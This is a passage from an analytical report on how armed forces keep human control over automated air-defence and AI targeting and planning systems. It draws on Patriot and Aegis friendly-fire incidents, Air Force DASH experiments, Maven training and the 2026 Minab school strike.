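| Picking out threats | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine | Gives the order to fire |
| Firing | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine | Stops the engagement if it is wrong |

Patriot and Aegis both rely on identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery or ship sends a radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

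An Aegis "doctrine" is a rule that the crew can switch on individually and limit to certain conditions, which makes it a form of prior control. Patriot's automatic mode is cruder. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes the mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement once it has begun. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

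When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step. The Army was pleased with the results. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 the Army had made automatic engagement the default in its official guidance.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The crew's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery.

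The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they did, killing the pilot and navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. Patriot's programmers had based the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles on those found worldwide, rather than on those Iraq was known to have, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land.

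The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought the poor connection to headquarters might help explain why they also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The ministry describes the crew as fully trained, while FlightGlobal calls them newly trained. Both may be right, because a crew can finish the course without practising on a false alarm. Their training covered generic threats and taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. US Central Command, which investigated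 separately, concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16. This time the pilot made the potentially fatal misjudgement, taking the battery for an enemy missile site and attacking its radar. The full report is classified, and the public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, omits how long he had to decide, how experienced the battery's crew was and whom either side could have called.

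After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April this safeguard failed. Hawley gives the sequence:

1. Radar interference created a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready."
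3. He meant them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the supposed target. There was no ballistic missile, but it found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley gives no exact time for the decision and does not describe this crew's experience, though he reports that the Army had reduced training and crew experience since 1991. The link to headquarters worked, but the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Closed-loop communication would not necessarily have helped, because a battery could have repeated the order word for word and still fired if no one said what the order would do.

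Central Command's official account is different. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it found that two batteries had misidentified the aircraft itself as a missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures. An Army board wanted to reprimand the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Stricter compliance with procedures might have saved White if the board was right, but would have changed little if Hawley was.

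The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile may land before permission arrives, so Hawley concludes that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction stopped the accidents, but the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

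The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, while some 60 batteries were monitoring the airspace.

When real targets are so rare, a large share of even a very accurate classifier's warnings will be false. A system that recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong. In the war itself, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. A crew that had learned only that the system was highly accurate would not have known how often to doubt its warnings.

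The board found that the main encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Finally, it criticised the largely automatic operation, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

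### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 the commanding general at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, whose laboratory took up the question, was not surprised by the shootings. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper.

Hawley argues that the Army trusted the machine naively and treated monitoring it as much the same job as operating it by hand. Pre-war training aimed to certify crews quickly so they could join the duty rota. It relied on what the Army's own board called "rote drills", and instructors judged crews by whether they completed the procedure. Hawley thinks this training makes people brittle in the same way as software, because both then fail on cases that nobody wrote a rule for. In his view, an automated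 system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whichever mode it is in.

He proposes that crews start by assuming the system is fallible, and learn from experience when to trust it and when to check it more closely. Training should be long and hands-on, with difficult cases that force people to think. Operators should exercise deliberate control over each engagement, and should stay in the job long enough to become good at it. Developers should try out prototypes with expert operators while they can still change the design. Most of these changes concern how the Army assigns people and buys equipment, so a better training course alone would not achieve them.

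Hawley is not confident that even this would be enough. He writes that people are very poor at supervising a machine for long periods, and that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for such work. He also does not want crews to intervene all the time, because a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who trusted the system too little.

Ding (2024) puts more weight on how the armed forces buy software, arguing that choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to how software contributed to the Patriot shootings and other military accidents, though human error also played a part. This explanation fits the overly broad missile criteria well, but Hawley's fits the launcher order better. Still, a screen that warned the director "this will fire" might also have prevented that shooting.

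### What the Army changed

According to Hawley, the Army accepted after 2003 that the Patriot system could be wrong. It added oversight to engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its courses. Instructors began teaching trainees to query the system to confirm or disprove its classification of a track.

As of 2017, however, the Army had not made training substantially longer, and most of the changes were additions to existing courses. The Army still routinely reassigned soldiers before they became experts. In operational tests of new software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. This suggests that they had learned to recognise the old accidents but not to handle new ones.

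Hawley's evidence is limited because he was assessing how far the Army had followed advice he had helped to give, and he does not report error rates from before and after the changes. His account shows that the problem persisted, but not whether it had become rarer.

### How the Navy organised Aegis

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army organised Patriot to favour the machine's decisions, while the Navy organised Aegis to favour people's. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The captain is on board and can give the order to fire, whereas a Patriot crew may depend on a headquarters it can barely contact.

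The paper's evidence on training and service culture comes largely from a 1991 Navy manual, which says that officers' training in combat systems never ends. The manual also teaches a scepticism that Patriot crews lacked, warning that IFF equipment may be faulty and that officers should send other aircraft to look at any aircraft that does not reply.

But the manual then requires them to assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. An officer who followed that instruction might well have fired on the Tornado. The manual appeared three years after the Navy's worst Aegis accident, so it cannot show what the crew involved had learned.

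### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian vessels in the Gulf. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. It climbed normally and stayed in its air corridor. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian fighter. They had assigned it a military IFF code that probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, and they reported that it was flying fast and descending, as if to attack.

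The flight lasted about seven minutes. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He ordered two missiles fired when the aircraft was nine miles away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. All 290 people on board died.

The first official account repeated what the crew had believed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its usual corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that it had been at 10,000 feet and climbing, at 400 to 475 miles per hour, inside the corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the two versions.

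According to newspaper accounts of Fogarty's report, the Aegis computer had the civilian aircraft's correct altitude, speed and bearing, but the crew misread them. Crew members who already expected an attack had to work out what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft, which is a broader claim than these accounts support.

Fogarty pointed to the effect of stress on the crew. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, and the approval memorandum in Fogarty (1988), *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, ordered an administrative censure withdrawn. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* in the Los Angeles Times. The Navy also began the TADMUS research on teamwork under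 stress.

Automation bias does not explain this accident well, because the crew would have done better to trust the machine. A person approved the launch, so a rule requiring human approval for every launch would have made no difference.

### USS Gettysburg

A month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American jet. The cruiser was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. On 22 December 2024, local time, it fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The cruiser's crew had identified the first as an anti-ship missile. The two airmen in that jet ejected before the interceptor struck, and both survived. The second interceptor passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

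USS Gettysburg's IFF and its data link with other units had been failing for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down and believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The captain had little awareness of what was happening around him, and his team could not help him regain it. Investigators blamed his decision to fire, but found that people at several levels could have prevented it.

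The cruiser coordinated air defence for the whole group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships. One officer complained, in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), that joint exercises had been a list to get through, with no time to repeat anything that failed. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

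U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) reports too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly enough to stop a colleague's mistake. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives. It has also spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults, after finding that the problem with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system affected other ships too. A working IFF system might have saved the jet despite the sailors' poor teamwork, and better training would not have fixed that system.

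### What the comparison can support

The Patriot and Aegis cases differ in too many ways to show that the Navy trained its crews better and therefore kept better control. Patriot crews in 2003 faced ballistic missiles that left almost no time for discussion, while the two cruisers were defending themselves and other ships at sea. Army crews changed jobs often. The equipment, enemies and decades were also different.

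There are also too few cases to isolate the effect of training. Two of 11 Patriot engagements were mistaken shootings, a rate of 18 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 per cent. Aegis has no comparable figure because the published accounts do not count how often crews correctly held fire. To measure that effect, the services would have to put crews with different training through the same simulated attacks, with friendly aircraft and faulty IFF mixed in.

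The cases are more informative about how control fails. Extra time would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have corrected itself. The Vincennes crew had several minutes but kept repeating the same mistaken assessment, so time helps only if someone uses it to recheck the assessment. In the Tornado and Gettysburg shootings, the crews lacked information that others in the force had. In the F/A-18 shooting over Iraq, the order arrived but did not have the effect the sender intended.

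Formal authority over firing did not protect anyone in these cases. The Tornado's crew died because soldiers used their right to fire in self-defence, and both Navy captains were entitled to hold fire. Moving authority upwards after the F/A-18 was shot down prevented further mistaken launches but weakened missile defence. Commanders who do this need to decide whether they would rather risk mistaken launches or missiles getting through.

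### Software that learns

Patriot's classifier followed criteria that people had written, so after the Tornado shootdown investigators could read them, see that they were too broad and recommend how to tighten them. A system that has learned from data may have no such list, so instructors cannot simply tell a crew which harmless aircraft the system might mistake for missiles. They would first have to test the system on thousands of recorded tracks, and again after every update.

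Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military system enters service, and so calls for certification before the government awards a contract. The missile criteria support the case for early scrutiny, since no crew could rewrite them in a minute. But "largely fixed" is too strong, because the Army changed its launch procedure during a war and the Navy repaired its IFF software after the Gettysburg shooting. The launcher rule also shows the danger of improvising, because crews had to apply a new safeguard before they had practised with it.

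Learned software has the same base-rate problem when real targets are rare. A better classifier will raise fewer false alarms, but a crew still needs to know how many friendly aircraft are flying for each real missile, and what is broken. People on the Gettysburg had seen the IFF fail repeatedly, but the sailors on watch that night did not know. The same would happen with learned software if engineers knew that the latest version confused tankers with bombers and nobody told the night shift.

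## Trials of AI in command posts

Patriot and Aegis crews each handle one kind of weapon, while officers in a command post choose among many weapons, units and plans. Some now use AI to propose targets, match weapons to them or draft whole operations. Armed forces have published impressive figures on how much faster AI makes a staff, but much less about what the staff does when the AI is wrong.

### The DASH experiments

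In 2025 the US Air Force ran three two-week experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, software developers built tools on the spot for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Each experiment dealt with one step of planning. The official accounts are Henley's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) for DASH 1, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) for DASH 2, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) for DASH 3.

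| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable, from attack to rescue | Choose the best weapon for an identified target | Draw up a complete course of action |
| Operators | US and Canadian | US | US, Canadian and British |
| Software teams | Four companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team | Six companies, one military team |
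| Speed | Average decision time fell to a seventh | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Options | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | No figure |
| Errors | Software about as error-prone as people | Software about as accurate as people | 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, against 48% of people's |

In DASH 1, the battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools. They then used the new software in scenarios that were "similar but not identical". Because the run without the software came first, any benefit from practice would have made the software look more effective. The later scenarios may also have differed in difficulty. A fairer test would give half of the crews the software first and swap the scenarios between the two halves.

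The developers also changed the tools during the experiment at the operators' request. This is a good way to build software, but it meant that crews tested tools fitted to their own habits, with the engineers in the room. Other crews may do worse when they use the finished product without engineers present.

These flaws cannot explain most of the gain in speed, since the software drafts a plan in under a minute regardless of who is watching. The comparison of quality in DASH 3 is much less reliable. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. His team had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a disabled naval vessel, and put the operators under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two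 years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but people often forgot or misremembered the contents under pressure. The company behind the best tool had converted every spreadsheet and narrative into a form its software could process.

More than 48 per cent of an experienced staff's plans for a familiar problem would probably be viable, and a typical tool would presumably fall short of the best one's 97 per cent. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The figures also compare software with people, but a commander needs to know how good the plans are when people choose them with the software's help. The Air Force has not published that.

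If software finds three times as many valid solutions as people do and has the same error rate, it also produces three times as many invalid ones. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The Air Force mentions one case in which 70 per cent of recommendations were valid, and says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of 300 options would be invalid. No crew can read 300 options in three minutes, so software has to rank them, and the ranking determines which ones people consider.

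The official accounts do not include how many bad recommendations the crews noticed or how many they accepted. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on workload and teamwork during DASH 2, so it may know more than it has released. The published evidence on this point is mostly about trust. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, arrived sceptical but came to trust the software as a starting point. She called some of its plans "about 80% solutions". Using such plans as drafts is reasonable if the crew can find what they get wrong or leave out. The organisers could test this by planting flawed plans among sound ones and counting how many of the flawed ones reach the commander.

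### Three tools in sequence

In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger wargame, Multi-DASH, which linked AI tools for several steps. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026), six companies and a military software team supplied the tools, and members of the Space Force worked beside the Air Force's battle managers. One tool identified and sorted whatever had appeared, another matched it with available forces, and a third drafted courses of action. In each run, the three tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

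Ohlund said the analysis was still under way but early trends matched the previous gains in speed. The most specific result so far is an anecdote from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and that with the tool it completed five or six. The team had also had a week's practice by then, so the software may not account for all of the improvement.

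Linking tools can compound errors. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time, err independently, and any one error spoils the plan, only about 73 per cent of finished plans will be sound. A crew that sees only the finished plan may also struggle to tell whether the fault lies in the identification, the choice of weapon or the plan itself. Multi-DASH would be a good setting to compare crews that inspect each step with crews that inspect only the result.

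The wargame also shows that faster planning does not change who has the authority to decide. Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and can only prepare options for a general. If a crew sends up six packages in the time it used to take to prepare one, the general has six times as many to consider, unless the organisation lets more people decide.

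In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund expects the human role to change. He describes a person in the loop as someone who helps to build the decision. For a person on the loop, the computer makes the recommendations, sorts them and puts them in order, and the person makes "some final decisions". This differs from the usual definition for weapons, under which a system acts without authorisation while a person supervises. Two officers could therefore agree to keep a human "on the loop" and mean different things, so an order should state which steps a person performs.

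### Maven in the XVIII Airborne Corps

The DASH tools were prototypes, but the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has used the Maven Smart System for years. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps and its contractors developed it. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise.

Without Maven, staff gathered images, sought permission to strike and matched targets with munitions largely by hand. Maven marks objects in satellite and other images for analysts to examine. It then sends the analyst's request to the person who chooses targets, then to the firing unit, and then back to analysts who assess the damage. The chain of command still approves each strike. The work between approvals changed most, because fewer people now have to copy, forward and chase information. Maven also shows each user only the data that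 their role and clearance permit, which lets allies work on the same system.

Probasco reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 and is widely regarded as the most efficient in US history. However, she gives no count of wrong targets for either group, and the corps developed its methods in exercises, while the earlier cell was fighting a war.

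Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If the same 20 people did nothing else and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

The corps changed its software and its methods together, in 90-day cycles that ended in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Each series began with simple simulations and built up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. Engineers from the companies worked beside the soldiers, taught them the system and noted what frustrated them. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it.

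Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This is only an anecdote, but it concerns control more directly than any of the DASH figures. The soldiers knew how the system normally performed, recognised that it had got worse, and were able and allowed to stop using it. Repeated exercises probably helped with all of this. A unit that first used Maven on deployment would have no earlier performance to compare it with.

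AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C" and listed a data-literate workforce among the things the corps still had to build.

### Maven's users and courses in 2026

Maven has since spread far beyond one corps. In 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget (CSET, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (quoted in Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). It was also moving into logistics, readiness and budgeting (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven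 available service-wide*, 2026).

This growth changes who needs training. The XVIII Airborne Corps learned the system over years, with engineers at hand. Many new users will start with a short course. DVIDS's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026) lists the Army's standard curriculum:

- two hours for senior leaders
- six hours for basic operators
- 40 hours for "builders", who turn raw data into applications for their unit

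The Army was also preparing a ten-day course for advanced builders. In June 2026 it trained 12 soldiers of a support group in Puerto Rico, who were to serve as the group's core data workers. Its instructors copied the displays of the unit that the group would replace, so the soldiers could practise on the products they would inherit.

The operator course concentrates on maps and layers of data. People need those skills to use Maven, but recognising a bad recommendation is a different skill. In the experiments on automation bias, practice with a machine's failures protected people against the kinds of failure they had practised. The six-hour course leaves little time for such practice. Senior leaders get only two hours of training, although they set the pace at which everyone else must check the system's output.

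Builders are a new role in the staff. According to EIN Presswire's *Building the Builders*, the 10th Mountain Division created a 40-hour course to train them because the Army could not produce enough. The division trained 33 people in the first round and planned to train more than 200 in a year. Students made a medical display, a drone tracker and a targeting dashboard. DVIDS's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (2026) describes a technical writer who wants to automate the production of operation orders.

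A staff officer who has built a dashboard knows where its data come from and can adapt it when the commander's question changes. In terms of the six dimensions of control, she understands the system better and can affect it more. But a division with 200 builders may have hundreds of home-made tools, and an officer who inherits one may not know that its author left out a list of protected sites. Commanders would be wise to let builders experiment freely with tools for medical statistics and to require an independent test of any tool that selects targets.

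### Staffs designed around AI agents

Maven speeds up the work of a staff whose basic structure dates from Napoleon, with separate sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and so on. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) proposes replacing that structure. The study, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares three designs in which AI agents do much of the planning.

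The Networked Staff keeps the familiar sections but makes them smaller and gives each its own agent. The intelligence agent might predict the enemy's moves and pass its predictions to the artillery agent, which looks for targets and checks the stock of shells. Officers who are experts in each field review the agents' work. Having a person at every stage slows the flow of information, and the design breaks down if the links between agents fail.

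In the Relational Staff, teams of agents compete. Each team runs a complete planning cycle in seconds, and a few officers, called "switchers", compare the finished plans. A commander could have one team plan a defence and another an early attack. Fewer people need training, but each must be able to judge a whole plan. An enemy could also cripple the staff by killing or deceiving these few officers.

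In the Adaptive Staff, a small group of officers directs a planning agent. Other agents repeatedly test its plans against supplies, readiness and the enemy's likely approach, and send back corrections while the officers continue to direct the work.

To compare the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini more than 200 texts on sociology, military staffs and Chinese doctrine. The models described how each design would fare against a Chinese blockade, a missile and air campaign, and a landing. In three workshops, groups of about ten experienced officers discussed the results. The models also scored the designs, with these averages:

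| Scenario | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air campaign | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |

The Adaptive Staff did best overall, and Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend starting experiments with it. They write in their summary that it scored highest in every scenario, but the Relational Staff scored highest in the landing scenario. They also give the Adaptive Staff an overall average of 4.39, but the mean of its three scenario averages, weighted equally, is 4.23, which would still put it first.

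A larger difficulty is that the scores are language models' ratings of hypothetical staffs, and no real staff tried planning with any of the designs. Jensen and Strohmeyer report that the differences are statistically significant, but asking a model the same question many times shows only how consistent its answers are, and consistent answers can still be wrong. The scores also compare the three designs only with one another, so they are not evidence that any of them would outperform an existing staff. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative and ask for several years of wargames with competing designs.

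The summary page for Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* states that the Pentagon's AI office funded the study and that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI. The researchers ran the models on Donovan, a Scale AI product.

Jensen and Strohmeyer favour a different design, but they think the human switchers of the Relational Staff offer a safeguard that a faster design may lack early in a blockade, when the rules of engagement are unclear and a mistake could start a war. They cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban missile crisis. A headquarters could also change designs as a crisis develops, which would be a form of C2 agility, but its officers would have to practise more than one design.

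### A staff that followed the machine's plan

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe watching officers use the AI tool Donovan in wargames at the US Army War College. In July 2025, one team asked it for a plan early in a game about the Pacific. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits, and the team based its own thinking on it. Thirty minutes into play, the officers realised that the plan could not work, but one of them still objected, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

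In another exercise that month, students wrote policy proposals on a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that such systems can only extend past patterns and cannot reason about the unprecedented. The exercise is weak evidence for so broad a claim, because the scenario did not mention Taiwan either and Donovan was running GPT-4o, which current models far surpass.

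The first story will probably stay relevant longer, because it concerns how people behave. A better model would have been less likely to fail to apply the resource limits, but officers may be even more reluctant to abandon a plan from a model that is usually right. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they had no matched team without AI for comparison. Still, this is one of the few accounts of what happened in a staff exercise after a bad recommendation. They advise officers to think about a problem before consulting the AI, and trainers to make the models fail in front of the officers. This advice fits the experimental results on early commitment and practice with failures.

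### NATO's workshop and exercise

NATO's centre of excellence for command and control (C2COE) held a workshop on how to bring AI into headquarters that direct whole campaigns. The centre's *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level* sets out seven recommendations from a group of researchers, which participants then discussed in groups of four or six. The workshop produced expert advice but no measurements, and participants suggested wargames to test the ideas.

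The researchers want roles to be fluid, so that authority and the machine's level of autonomy can change with the situation. This would help a headquarters cope with a surge of work, but it carries a risk also seen in the Patriot launcher order in Iraq. If the machine's authority can change during a shift, every order depends on everyone knowing how much authority it currently has. Staff would need to practise announcing and confirming such changes.

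Another recommendation is system literacy, which means understanding the whole arrangement of people and machines well enough to supervise it and challenge its output. The researchers think staff must keep renewing this understanding. They also want training to reproduce the pressures of real operations, and people to keep practising the skills that machines take over. One participant asked what exactly humans can do better, and that question should be answered before anyone designs such a course.

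The researchers also want machines to learn from their users' preferences. The robot experiments showed that a machine can learn a bad habit as readily as a good one. The researchers seem aware of this, since they recommend regular outside checks to stop people and machines from drifting towards the same view.

In October 2025, NATO's air command used Exercise STEADFAST DUEL 2025 to try a new way of organising the control of air operations, for the first time around the clock and with three air operations centres. Analysts from NATO's lessons-learned centre (JALLC) visited three sites, followed the production of the daily order that assigns air missions, and interviewed key staff. According to JALLC's *Exercise STEADFAST DUEL 2025* (2026), they made recommendations on producing the order, staffing and readiness, communication systems and terminology, and future trials.

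The details are classified, and the public summary contains no measurements and no assessment of AI. It suggests that ordinary matters such as staffing and shared vocabulary needed attention when NATO reorganised its air command. These matters would still need attention if the command used an AI system.

NATO used its own version of Maven in the exercise. Vanderostyne (2026), in *Centralised Command, Distributed Control, Disconnected Training?*, presents this as a demonstration of AI-supported command, but he also sees a persistent gap between training and real conditions. He thinks participants would have made significantly different tactical decisions if they had faced jamming and overloaded data links. Vanderostyne, an experienced air battle manager, cites an analysis of recent exercises but does not give its figures. If he is right, staff could leave such an exercise trusting a display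 that would be incomplete or late in war.

### Targeting in the war with Iran

US forces used Maven in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). As of September the Pentagon had neither released its investigation nor publicly accepted responsibility. Most of what is known about the targeting comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

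The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In 2019 a US analyst noted changes at the site in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database that staff use to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that others reviewed the building several more times without correcting the database. These reviews gave little protection because the targeting relied on that database.

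Reviewers would also have looked at the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to former military officials in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the White House's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Reviewing each one for an hour would take 21 people working around the clock for two days. The officials did not disclose how many reviewers there were or how long they spent on each target.

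More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look at other evidence. Someone who saw the current image beside the old label had little reason to doubt the label. Comparing the current image with older ones would have shown that walls and a separate entrance had appeared. The school also had its own website.

Staffing may also have mattered. The same officials cited cuts to the units that protect civilians, which never reviewed the site. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the administration ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials also told her that the administration had lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force. Nobody has shown that the programme would have caught this error, but a second look at the same screen cannot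 replace a check by a separate team with its own sources.

Commanders had the authority to request further checks on the intelligence behind a target through target vetting, an optional procedure in US doctrine. It is unclear whether anyone used it for the school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Headquarters staff will be tempted to skip an optional check when they have the most targets to process, so commanders could make vetting compulsory for old records or for buildings close to civilian sites.

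Officials involved in the inquiry spoke of overreliance on AI, while the former officials in Albergotti's article blamed the people who kept the target lists. The former officials thought AI might well have identified the school if anyone had asked it to compare images or search the internet. Both accounts can be true, because software can rank a target correctly from a false record, and hurried staff may take the target's place on the list as a sign that someone has checked it. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) points out that no public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself.

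Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that AI helps his staff process information and that people keep final authority over what to strike. More than 120 House Democrats had asked whether a person verified this target, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Cooper's general statement does not answer their question, because a person can approve a strike without verifying the record behind it. The Pentagon has declined to comment while the investigation continues, and President Trump has said he does not think the United States was to blame.

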